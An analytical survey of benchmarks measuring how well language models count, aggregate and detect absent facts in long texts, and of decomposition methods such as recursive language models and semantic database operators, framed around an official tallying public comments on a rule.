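The official can also reduce the risk by accepting some false matches in order to miss fewer comments. The official can look up a comment that the model wrongly lists as mentioning insurance and reject it in a minute, but a wrong answer of "none" leaves nothing to look up. It therefore makes sense to ask for every comment that might concern insurance, with a quotation from each, and to leave out any instruction that encourages the model to answer "none" when it is unsure.

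## The three kinds of question asked of the same documents

Most tests of totals and absence use different texts from the tests of single facts, so a gap between the scores could come from the texts. RIKER and *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test based on hospital records, avoid this problem by using the same documents for all three kinds of question.

### Documents written from a database

RIKER's documents describe a small invented business world. A program generates them from a database, which also serves as the answer key, and keeps them consistent with each other. For example, the agent who closes a lease is also the one named in the sales reports about it. If the program filled in each document separately, one employee could have three managers, and it would make little sense to ask which manager wrote the most evaluations.

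| Kind of question | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Single-document | What is the monthly rent? How long does the lease last, given its start and end dates? |
| Aggregation | What is the total monthly rent across all leases? Which of two landlords has more leases? |
| Absence | What is the rent on a lease between two people who appear nowhere? What is the early termination fee in a lease that doesn't have one? |

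In the first study, dated December 2025, Roig tested 33 open models on 110 documents totalling 32,000 tokens. Of these models, 24 could also take 369 documents (128,000 tokens), and 11 could take 637 documents (200,000 tokens). About half the questions were about a single document, 40% required aggregation across documents, and 10% asked about things that were not in the documents. Every model answered each set eight times.

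Roig generated three more collections at 128,000 tokens to check whether the scores depended on the particular documents. Across the four collections, the overall scores of the two strongest models in this check varied by only 1.5 points, while the weakest model's varied by 6.1.

### Totals fall faster than single facts

Each cell in the table gives the percentages at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

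| Model | Single-document accuracy | Aggregation accuracy | Fabrication rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 → 94.0 → 88.8 | 92.6 → 80.8 → 59.6 | 40.9 → 9.6 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 → 92.3 → 83.5 | 95.5 → 75.5 → 55.5 | 34.1 → 20.0 → 24.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 84.5 → 87.6 → 81.4 | 86.6 → 70.6 → 55.2 | 6.8 → 15.8 → 24.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6 → 83.4 → 75.5 | 87.5 → 51.9 → 46.9 | 28.4 → 47.1 → 48.9 |
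| GLM-4.6 | 93.6 → 91.4 → 47.3 | 86.6 → 69.1 → 19.6 | 10.2 → 22.9 → 78.6 |

Roig's conclusion that aggregation is consistently harder than finding single facts holds only for the longer texts. Nine of the 33 models did better on aggregation at 32,000 tokens, but none of the 24 tested at 128,000 tokens did. All 11 models tested up to 200,000 tokens lost more accuracy on aggregation than on single facts.

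The number of leases also rises from 10 to 60 in the longer collections, so a question about the total rent involves six times as many numbers. RIKER can't show how much of the decline comes from the extra text and how much from the extra items. Shan and colleagues could vary the two separately with their planted city scores.

Some wrong totals come from answers cut off at the output limit, usually a sign that the model has started repeating itself. At 200,000 tokens, this happened to Qwen3-Next-80B on 13.3% of aggregation questions. Excluding those questions would raise its accuracy from 59.6% to about 69%, still well below its 80.8% at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-480B never hit the limit, but its aggregation accuracy still fell by 31 points.

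### Good readers that make things up

Models that find facts reliably can still often make up answers. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3 answered 88.3% of single-document questions correctly, but it made up answers to 30.4% of the questions about things absent from the documents. Its accuracy on aggregation questions was 46.2%.

The fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens are unreliable because they come from only about 11 questions. This probably explains why Qwen3-Next-80B seems to fabricate four times as often on the shortest texts as on the middle ones.

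*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reported a much larger study that March, with 35 open models and many more questions. It found that Qwen3-Next-80B's rate at 32,000 tokens was 7%, not 41%. The table shows each selected model's lowest rate at any setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
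| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

The lowest fabrication rate for any model rises from 1.19% at 32,000 tokens to 10.25% at 200,000, but this exaggerates the effect of length because the two figures come from different models. GLM-4.5, which had the 1.19% rate, can't process 200,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B, the best of the 11 models that can, went from 7.04% to 10.25%. GLM-4.6 got much worse with length. It did as well as Qwen3-Next-80B on short texts but fabricated answers to most of the questions about absent things on the longest ones.

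These rates are also best cases, because Roig picked each model's lowest rate across several temperatures and types of hardware. The median model's lowest rate at 32,000 tokens was about 25%. Some of the differences between runs are chance. For example, two servers with the same hardware and settings gave fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% for Qwen3-235B.

### Why the two abilities come apart

Two models in the larger study find facts about equally well but differ greatly in how often they fabricate. At 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5 Air answered 91.5% of single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. Their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%.

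To answer a question about a lease, a model has to find the passage that matches best. If the lease doesn't exist, the model also has to detect that the best match is about something else. A model that always answered from the best match could get every question about a single document right and still fabricate an answer whenever it was asked about a lease that didn't exist.

In the first study, the small Llama 3.2 1B fabricated less often at 128,000 tokens than Llama 4 Maverick (32.9% against 47.1%), but it answered only 7.8% of single-document questions correctly.

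Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication comes from training and depends more on a model's family than on its size. The results support the claim about training. Qwen3 4B fabricated 57% of the time at 32,000 tokens, while a later version of the same size did so 25% of the time. The evidence for the claim about families is weaker, because rates within the Qwen3 family range from 7% to 57%, and the rate in the GLM family rose with each version, from 1.2% for GLM-4.5 to 7.0% for GLM-4.6 and 16.3% for GLM-4.7.

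### What temperature changes

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Many people use zero for factual work because they believe randomness causes mistakes.

Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig takes this as evidence that a temperature of 0 can make fabrication worse for most models.

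That conclusion doesn't follow. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would have the lowest fabrication rate about 25% of the time, so one of the three above zero would be best about 75% of the time. Zero had the lowest rate in 47% of cases, nearly twice its expected share. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures is only about two points.

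Temperature has a much clearer effect on endless repetition. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B kept generating until it hit its output limit in 14% of responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of one. If the most likely next token always continues a repeated phrase, a model at temperature zero will keep repeating it. A little randomness can break the loop.

This matters most for aggregation questions, because they trigger most of the loops. But ending the loops doesn't guarantee better answers. When Roig raised GLM-4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200,000 tokens, loops fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%.

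### Stronger models on the same test

Neither of Roig's studies includes a leading closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, June 2026) reports results for 91 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and many newer open models that reason before answering.

Across these models, accuracy on aggregation fell more than twice as fast with length as accuracy on single facts, and fabrication changed less than either. The best models stayed far more accurate than those in Roig's studies. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning answered 97.9% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 95.25% at 200,000. Without reasoning, it scored only 88.7% at 32,000 tokens.

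GPT-5.4's overall score is too high to hide very weak aggregation. In Roig's larger study, the three kinds of question counted about equally. If they did here too, GPT-5.4 must have got at least 86% of the aggregation questions right at 200,000 tokens, even if all its errors were on those questions. Qwen3-Next-80B got about 60% of them right in Roig's first study.

GPT-5.4 did much worse in Sandlund's small test on OOLONG's labelled texts (47.9% at 320,000 tokens), where it had to classify the items itself, whereas RIKER's leases state the rent outright. Together, the results suggest that a strong reasoning model can now total a few dozen clearly stated figures fairly reliably, which is much easier than deciding whether each of 2,000 comments opposes a rule.

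RIKER's documents are also cleaner than real ones. They come from templates and have no scanning errors or contradictions between sources. Roig presents the test as a minimum standard, reasoning that a system that fails on simple invented documents will also fail on real ones. A high score doesn't guarantee success on messier text.

Roig's studies also involve commercial interests. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to businesses. Signal65, the research firm that published Lewis's report in partnership with Kamiwaza, provided servers for the studies. The automatic scoring leaves little room for bias in marking individual answers, but outside replication would still help. The first paper also has some inconsistencies, such as giving GLM-4.6's overall accuracy at 200,000 tokens as 34.3% in one table and 26.6% in the discussion.

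### Long patient histories

*MedLoCoMo* starts from the anonymised records of 100 hospital patients with many admissions. A language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the notes from each admission into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. Each patient's conversations, joined in order, average about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens.

Some of the 17,892 questions, such as why doctors chose a treatment, can be answered from one hospital admission. Others require several admissions, including frequency questions about how often something happened. A third of all the questions have no answer in the patient's history. Each of these closely resembles an answerable question, but a small change leaves it without support.

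| Model | Single-admission | Frequency | Unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8% | 27.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 34.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 24.0% | 53.0% |
| Lingshu-32B, a medical model | 27.5% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.1 did well on single-admission and unanswerable questions but got only about a third of the frequency questions right. Small errors over a long count are probably not the main reason for the low score on frequency questions, because 87% of the multi-admission questions involve only two or three admissions.

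Qwen3.5-27B beats Qwen3.5-9B by 9 points on single-admission questions and 54 points on unanswerable ones, yet does worse on frequency questions. Excessive caution may be part of the reason. The larger model may be treating answerable frequency questions as unanswerable, which would be a false absence.

The answer key could also be at fault. Qwen3-235B wrote the questions and answers as well as the conversations, and in RIKER it got many totals wrong on long texts. People checked about 300 of the questions and found no errors, so the key can't have many. Still, RIKER's database is a more trustworthy source of totals.

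Lingshu-32B's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because an answer to an unanswerable question earns credit only if it matches one of a list of accepted phrases, such as "cannot be determined". A refusal to answer that used other wording would get no credit.

### The full record or selected parts

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 of these questions to test whether models do better with less text. Four small open models received either the full history or up to 7,000 tokens chosen from it. In one version, called semantic retrieval, another model first reduced each admission to at most ten short facts, and a search then picked the facts closest in meaning to the question.

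With the full history, the models correctly handled 14.8% of the unanswerable questions on average. With semantic retrieval, they handled 33.5%.

Much of this gain comes from Mistral 7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history. Akinrele and colleagues counted the rest as wrong. Mistral's score on unanswerable questions rose from 17.1% to 62.2% with semantic retrieval. The table averages only the other three models.

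| What the models received | Single-admission | Frequency | Unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 69% | 43% | 14% |
| Most recent admissions | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Selected facts (semantic retrieval) | 59% | 35% | 24% |
| Selected passages | 76% | 44% | 22% |
| Selected passages and facts | 78% | 47% | 25% |

Without Mistral, semantic retrieval improves the score on unanswerable questions by about 10 points instead of 19. It also lowers the other two scores, so the models may just be declining to answer more often because they have less information. Combining passages and facts is more promising because it raises all three scores.

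The "full" history was often incomplete. Qwen3-8B, one of the three remaining models, had a window of 32,000 tokens, less than half the average history length given by *MedLoCoMo*. Even if the average was only 35,000 tokens, as Akinrele and colleagues estimate, many histories would not have fitted. Some of the benefit of retrieval may therefore come from supplying text that was missing from the "full" history.

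The scores on unanswerable questions also poorly predict how stronger models perform. GPT-5.1 got 90.2% of them right with the whole history in its context window.

Scores on frequency questions are even harder to compare between the two studies. Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model than GPT-5.1, scored 42% with the full history, above GPT-5.1's 34.1%. The studies used different samples, and they used different models to mark the answers. When Akinrele and colleagues had two models mark the same answers, the marks agreed only 78.7% of the time.

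In the smaller study, selecting passages and facts raised single-admission accuracy by 8 points and frequency accuracy by 4. The smaller gain for frequency makes sense because counting requires every relevant admission, not just the best match.

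## Reading in pieces and counting with code

Decomposition has a model read a very long text one piece at a time. Like searching for the best passages, this avoids reading everything at once, but it still covers all the text. If the totals are then correct, the earlier failures came from reading everything in one pass, not from misunderstanding individual items.

Splitting can also introduce errors. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) traces errors to the length of each input, links between pieces that a model misses when it reads them separately, and the merging of partial answers. Errors from length can grow faster than the length itself, so shorter pieces can help a lot, but a single pass avoids the other two kinds of error. Splitting should therefore work best when a model can judge each item on its own and the answers are easy to combine, as when the official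 counts comments that oppose the rule.

### How a recursive language model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system in which the main model never has the whole text in its context window. With the official's comments, it would work like this:

1. The system stores the comments as a variable in a programming session. It tells the model the question, the length of the text and how to access it.
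2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and learns, for example, that each comment starts with a number.
3. The model writes a loop that cuts the text into slices and sends each slice to a second model with a question, such as whether the comment opposes the rule.
4. The session stores the replies in another variable. The main model sees only a shortened printout, so the replies don't fill its context window.
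5. The model writes code that combines the replies, for example by adding up the yeses, and returns the result.

A few lines of code can make 2,000 calls, which would take far more output tokens if the model wrote out each request itself. The final answer can also come directly from a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write.

Zhang and colleagues vary the depth of the system. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the models it calls can write code and make calls of their own.

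### Results on OOLONG

The May 2026 revision reports results for 50 OOLONG questions. To answer them, a model must sort a collection of general-knowledge questions into six categories, such as places, people and numbers. A second test, OOLONG-Pairs, has 20 tasks based on the same collection. In each task, the model must find every pair of users who meet a condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

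| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Average cost | OOLONG-Pairs (F1), 32,000 tokens | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 reading directly | 44.0% | $0.14 | 0.1% or less | $0.16 |
| Code only (depth 0) | 36.0% | $0.37 | 43.9% | $0.69 |
| Code and model calls (depth 1) | 56.0% | $0.43 | 58.0% | $0.33 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0% | $0.51 | 76.0% | $0.39 |

On OOLONG, code alone did worse than direct reading because keyword rules can't label the questions reliably. The model calls account for the 12-point improvement, but that is only six questions out of 50, so some of it could be chance. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 52.0% with GPT-5 when it had the text in a file.

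The jump on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance, but much of it probably comes from generating pairs with code rather than from better reading. In one run the answer contained 10,731 pairs, which is every possible pairing of 147 users. A model that answers directly has to write out all of them, while a recursive language model only has to find the 147 users and can then produce the pairs with a short loop. Code without any model calls already reached 43.9%.

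Even 58% on OOLONG seems low for a method that should prevent most counting mistakes. One reason may be that the slices are too large. GPT-5 made roughly ten calls for a simple task, so in a text with 3,182 questions each call would still cover about 300. Another may be OOLONG's scoring rule, which gives almost no credit for a large count that is a few percent off.

Costs varied widely around the average. The median run cost less than the median direct reading, but a few runs where the model struggled to find an answer were very expensive. Runs could also be slow because the system made its calls one at a time. In later work on short programs for MRCR and GraphWalks, Zhang and colleagues let the model send calls in parallel batches.

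### When the model writes a bad program

A recursive language model can fail even when every slice is easy, because the main model still has to write a suitable program and use its result. In one OOLONG-Pairs task, Qwen3-Coder, an open model, labelled the items, built the list of pairs and stored it in a variable. It then repeated the work several times and wrote a different, wrong answer instead of using the stored list.

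In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two categories was more common among the 3,182 questions, but the code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce stops after the first 1,000. The answer was still correct, because a large sample is often enough to show which category is more common. The same program would have given a badly wrong count. A reader would have to check the code to learn that the system had skipped two-thirds of the text.

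Counting errors can also return in the final step if a model combines the answers. An example in the system's instructions finds how many jobs a man had by asking a model about each slice, then giving all the replies to a model to combine. That is reasonable for jobs, since two slices may mention the same one, but a model that combines 2,000 yes-or-no answers could miscount them, so the official should have code add them up.

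More layers of calls don't always help. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0% at depth 1 to 26.0% at depth 2, probably because it often made syntax errors and the models it called made them too.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other open models, using 20 questions for each test.

| Model and test | Direct reading | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
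| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, OOLONG | 0.0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, needle test | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, needle test | 100% | 85% | 70% |

According to Wang's appendix, DeepSeek found the answers when it read the text directly, but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang presents its rise from zero as evidence that the method helps a model that fails on long texts, but the result doesn't show that splitting the text improved DeepSeek's counting.

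Formatting also exaggerates Kimi's decline. In one case Kimi computed a count of 5 but returned the line of code that would print the number instead of the number itself. The texts were no longer than about 65,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage over direct reading only above about 16,000 tokens.

On the needle tests, direct reading was already perfect, so the extra steps could only add errors and delay. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to answer directly, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have learned in training, instead of the "magic number" hidden in the text.

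Some of these failures disappear if the model doesn't write the loop. *LCM* (2026) describes a system in which the model supplies a question and a file, and fixed software applies the question to every item. This prevents the model from writing a loop that stops after 1,000 lines, though it can still supply the wrong question.

### Counting events in an agent's history

An AI agent that edits software or moves around a simulated home leaves a record of its actions and their results. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, built a system called TallyMem that answers questions about these records by running queries:

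1. Before any question arrives, TallyMem makes a table with one row per step. The columns include the tool, the action, the objects involved and the outcome. A program fills in some columns and a model fills in the others.
2. When a question arrives, a model writes a query that specifies which steps to include, which events to match, and whether to count, list or group them.
3. A program runs the query on every row. It gives the result, with the numbers of the matching steps, to the model that writes the answer.

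In one example, Qwen3-32B read all 150 steps of a history and miscounted five of eight types of action. With the query's result, it gave all eight counts correctly.

Yang and colleagues also generated 645 questions and computed the correct answers from the raw records. TallyMem answered 93.8% of them correctly, compared with 49.3% for direct reading. That comparison favors TallyMem because none of the software histories fit into the space allowed for direct reading. A fairer test used 20 household histories in which the model could see every step it had to count. As the average number of events rose from 14 to 27 to 53, accuracy with direct reading fell from 100% to 85% to 80%, while TallyMem stayed at 100%.

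So models can miscount when reading directly even if nothing is hidden, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the fall to 80% amounts to only four histories and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, declined less. When the models could see every relevant step, their wrong totals were mostly too high. Missed items alone would make totals too low, so the models must also have counted some events twice or included events that didn't qualify.

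The query helped most with large counts. On questions with more than 100 matching events, Qwen3-32B scored 2.7% when given selected steps alone and 48.6% when given the query as well. On questions with 15 or fewer, it scored 72.9% without the query and 71.2% with it. The group with more than 100 events had only 37 questions, and Yang and colleagues used TallyMem's own queries to assign questions to it, which may favour the system.

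On the change histories of 99 software projects, TallyMem scored 49.0% overall and direct reading scored 39.2%. On the counting questions alone, direct reading scored higher, at 52.5% to TallyMem's 47.5%, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Questions the table cannot answer

A program can count only what the table records. One set of questions asked how many commands had returned a non-zero exit code, which usually signals an error. TallyMem's table had no column for exit codes, so its queries counted steps marked as failures instead. But a text search that finds nothing, for example, returns a non-zero code, and the table might list it as a success. TallyMem got 30.6% of these questions right. Yang and colleagues wrote better queries by hand, but those scored only 22.2%, because no query could recover the missing information.

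The model could then write any program and had access to the original records, which did contain the exit codes. None of the 36 programs read those records.

Badly chosen queries caused more of TallyMem's errors than gaps or mistakes in the table did. After excluding unclear cases and those with flawed answer keys, Yang and colleagues examined 104 errors that the system made once it had a query result.

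| Source of the error | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The query asked for the wrong thing | 51 |
| The table was wrong | 21 |
| The model gave a wrong answer despite a sufficient result | 21 |
| The error concerned something the query didn't cover | 11 |
| The program ran the query incorrectly | 0 |

A query for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". In questions about how often an agent had changed a file, 21 of 36 queries also counted the times it had only viewed the file. Correct queries raised accuracy on those questions from 75.0% to 97.2%. Unlike a total from direct reading, each query result lists its search terms and matching steps, so a person can spot mistakes like these.

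When a query matches nothing, TallyMem usually discards the empty result instead of reporting zero, because the query may have used the wrong word.

### When reading the whole text works better

Splitting a text helps less when the answer depends on how its parts fit together. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about the stories of 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. The models read the whole book, searched it once, or searched it up to eight times.

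| Model | Whole novel | Up to eight searches | One search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 60.6% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 50.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher with the whole novel than with repeated searches. GPT-4.1 mini showed no gain, so reading everything helps only if the model handles long inputs well.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a few passages but weak evidence against reading every piece. Each search returned three passages of 512 tokens, so even eight searches covered at most about 12,300 tokens, or 5% of an average English novel. Du and colleagues did not test a system that read every chapter separately. The questions are also about the story, not totals over thousands of items.

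Search works much better when one short passage contains what the model needs. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an agent that has to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar book of about a million characters. The agent searches for a word from the sentence and reads 36 lines around a match. Counting something across the whole book this way would be hard.

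### Database operators that call a model for every row

Database researchers have turned reading in pieces into standard commands called semantic operators. A semantic filter takes a condition in ordinary language, such as "opposes the rule", and keeps the rows for which a model answers yes. According to *PLOP* (2026), a basic filter makes one model call per row, and a basic join, which matches rows with each other, makes one per pair of rows. Filtering the official's comments would take 2,000 calls. Comparing every comment with every other, for instance to find contradictions, would take almost two million.

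When a filter is followed by an ordinary count, the database does the arithmetic. A semantic aggregate instead uses a model to combine the rows. If the rows don't all fit into the context window, the system in *Sema* (2026) can combine them in groups and then combine the results. This suits summarizing the objections, but it is a poor way to count them.

Calls to the language model take most of the time, so much of the research tries to make fewer of them. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a fast model scores every document and a slower one judges only those with uncertain scores. The user sets an accuracy target, and harder filter conditions need more calls to the slower model.

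*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls by reusing earlier results. If the official has already found every comment that mentions insurance, a filter for complaints about insurance premiums can skip the rest. Reusing results is safe only if the system correctly works out how the two conditions are related, so SemReuse audits a sample and gives guarantees for recall and precision. In the paper's experiments, it reduced the work by a factor of up to 15.4.

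Accuracy that is good enough for a filter may be too low for a count. If the official sets a target of 90% and the system just meets it, 200 of the 2,000 labels could be wrong. If all those errors ran in one direction, a true total of 1,240 could come out as low as 1,040 or as high as 1,440.

These targets also usually measure agreement with the expensive model, which itself makes mistakes. *PROBE* (2026), which covers both filters and joins, judges the quality of its results against separate benchmark labels and explicitly does not assume that the model's labels are correct.

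Some systems also estimate how many rows a filter will match before running it. These estimates help the database choose an efficient order of operations, so they don't replace the final count. *SemCEB* (Zimmerer, 2026) tests such estimates on 102 queries.

### One call for each comment

Suppose the official's program sends each of the 2,000 comments to a model separately and asks whether the comment opposes the rule, yes or no. Each call contains about 200 tokens of comment and perhaps 100 of instructions, so the job takes about 600,000 input tokens, compared with 400,000 for a single pass. The program saves each answer next to the comment's number and repeats any call that returns anything other than yes or no. Once it has 2,000 answers, it counts the yeses.

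| Possible error | With one call per comment |
| --- | --- |
| The model loses its place and skips a comment | Gone |
| The model counts a comment twice | Gone |
| The model adds up incorrectly | Gone |
| The model runs out of output tokens before the total | Gone, if each answer is short |
| The model misjudges a comment | Remains |
| The question is badly worded | Remains, and affects every call |
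| The answer depends on another comment | Remains, and may get worse |

Putting 100 comments in each call would cut the repeated instructions from 200,000 tokens to 2,000, but it would bring back some of the errors avoided by using one comment per call. In one run shown by Zhang and colleagues, the code prompts the model to give each item's category on a separate line. If the model skipped a line, every later category in that batch would be assigned to the wrong item. Asking for the comment's number with each answer would let the program detect this.

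When the model judges each comment in a separate call, its chance of misjudging one no longer depends on the size of the collection. Errors still add up, but a model that judges 99.9% of comments correctly would typically miscount by only one or two, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

A less accurate model can also produce a nearly correct total. Suppose it labels 95% of the 1,240 opposing comments as opposing, and wrongly labels 5% of the other 760 the same way. Its total is 1,178 + 38 = 1,216, which is 24 too low, although it has mislabeled 100 comments.

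The same error rates would make a count of something rare far too high. If 40 comments mention insurance, the model finds 38 of them but also wrongly counts 98 of the other 1,960, for a total of 136, more than three times the true number. If no comment mentions insurance, it still counts about 100. The official can read those 100 and reject them, but can't use the uncorrected total.

A badly worded question distorts the count more because the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the official would not count 760 of the comments as opposed, and 200 of those support the rule's aim but object to its cost. If the question doesn't say how to treat those 200 and the model counts them all as opposed, the total is 200 too high. Repeating the calls is unlikely to reveal the problem. When Yang and colleagues had a model write five queries for the same question, the queries tended to repeat the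 same choice.

Separate calls also hide connections between comments. A clinic might write only that it agrees with the state hospital association, whose own comment opposes the rule. A model given only the clinic's comment can't tell whether the clinic opposes the rule, but a model given the whole collection might be able to. The program could first pick out the comments that refer to others, then send each one to the model with the comment it refers to. A person who sends two comments is also counted twice unless the program matches the names, so the official has to decide whether the summary should report the number of people or the number of comments.

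## Model-written summaries of whole collections

An official with 2,000 comments is more likely to ask a model for a summary than for a count. Suppose the model writes: "Most respondents opposed the rule, mainly because of its cost. All the hospitals asked for more time to comply." This summary contains no numbers, but its claims still depend on many comments.

| What the summary contains | What has to be true |
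| --- | --- |
| "Most respondents opposed the rule" | More than half of the comments oppose it |
| "mainly because of its cost" | Opponents raise cost more often than any other reason |
| "All the hospitals asked for more time" | No hospital left this request out |
| No mention of insurance | Nobody raised insurance, or too few did to matter |

The omission of insurance is the hardest part to judge. Every summary leaves most things out, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But an official who wants to know whether anybody raised insurance will probably take the omission to mean that nobody did.

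### Whether the test results carry over

The main reason to expect the same failures is that a summary needs much of the same information as a count. A model can't tell which objection is the most common without estimating how often each one appears. People who request a summary also rarely tell the model to list the relevant comments first, a step that greatly improved accuracy in the experiments with planted city scores. Asking the model to check its own summary may not help much, since models usually overlooked missing facts when Fox and colleagues had them judge medical notes.

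On the other hand, a summary can be right even if the model misses many comments. In the official's collection, 1,240 of the 2,000 comments oppose the rule, or 62%. If a model overlooks 30% of the comments at random, that leaves about 868 opposing comments out of 1,400, still 62%. But if it overlooks half of the opposing comments and only a tenth of the others, that leaves 620 opposing comments and 684 others, and the model will wrongly report that most comments don't oppose the rule. So a claim about "most" comments is reliable only if the model misses all kinds of comment about equally often.

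Many products also don't give the model the whole collection at once. If a system labels each comment separately and counts the labels with code, tests where a model reads a long text in one pass don't predict the system's accuracy well.

To find out who is right, researchers can change the balance of opinion in a collection and see whether the summary changes with it. They can also shuffle the documents, which should make no difference. For systems that label each comment, they can compare the labels with those of people who haven't seen the system's output. The most direct test would give the same model the same collection both whole and in pieces.

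### Points repeated across 100 documents

For *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), Laban, Fabbri and colleagues made collections in which they knew exactly which documents contained each point. For each collection, they had a model write 100 conversations or news articles on a topic, about 93,000 tokens in total, with every point in at least five documents. A system had to summarise the points about one subject, such as coping with exam stress, and cite all the documents that support each point.

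The coverage score is the share of expected points that appear in the summary, with half credit for a partial match. The citation score is the F1 of the cited documents, averaged over the points the summary covers. The table shows both scores when the models had all the documents and when they had only about 15,000 tokens of relevant ones.

| | Coverage, all documents | Citation, all documents | Coverage, relevant ones only | Citation, relevant ones only |
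| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 76.6 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 74.5 | 73.9 |

Given all 100 documents, Claude 3 Opus covered about as many points as people who were given only the relevant ones, but its citations were far worse. We should expect this if models miss many documents. A model that misses half of them at random will still find a point that appears in five documents 97% of the time, but it will find only half of the point's sources on average.

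Some of the low citation scores may have another cause. A model might notice all five documents but cite only two as examples, even though the instructions ask for every source. The Claude models' citations were generally more precise than complete, which fits this explanation.

One of the paper's examples shows the limits of checking citations. Documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95 all mention studying for 25 minutes and then taking a five-minute break. The summary includes this advice but cites documents 79 and 80. A reader who opens both will find that only document 79 supports the advice, but can't tell from the summary that four other conversations also mention it.

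Scores also depended on where the relevant documents were placed. GPT-4o's combined score for coverage and citation was 24.1 when they came last and 13.8 when they came first. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when they came first (47.1) than when they came last (38.9). If the official's comments are in order of arrival and an organised campaign sends most of its comments in the last week, a model with GPT-4o's bias could give the campaign too much weight.

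All these models are obsolete, and current ones would probably score much higher. The estimate for people is rough because it comes from only ten summaries by two people. Laban and colleagues also told every system how many points to include, which an official wouldn't know in advance.

### Changing the balance of opinion

A summary can include every important point and still give the wrong impression of how many people agree with each one. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which publishes the share of critics who liked each film. Models summarized about 27 short reviews of a film, and a separate program rated how positive the summary was.

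The correlation between these ratings and the share of positive reviews was 0.90 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.84 for those written by the website's staff. By this measure, GPT-4 conveyed the balance of opinion very well.

DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews, deleted between 10% and 100% of the positive or the negative ones, and had the models write new summaries. GPT-4 did much worse, and its correlation fell to 0.68. The models generally changed the tone of their summaries too little, and the share of positive reviews had to change a lot before they sounded noticeably different.

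DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included the original summaries. If GPT-4 had already learned what critics thought of a film, it could get the tone right without weighing the reviews, and deleting some of them would make what it had learned misleading. A model won't have been trained on comments on a new rule, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how well it would summarise them. The score may also have fallen because removing the most strongly worded reviews makes the rest harder to summarise.

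The order of the reviews also affected the tone of the summaries, although GPT-4 was less sensitive to it than most of the models.

The reviews of a film came to only about 800 tokens, so a model can misjudge the balance of a collection even when length isn't the problem. If opposition to the official's rule fell from 80% to 55%, the wording of a summary might barely change.

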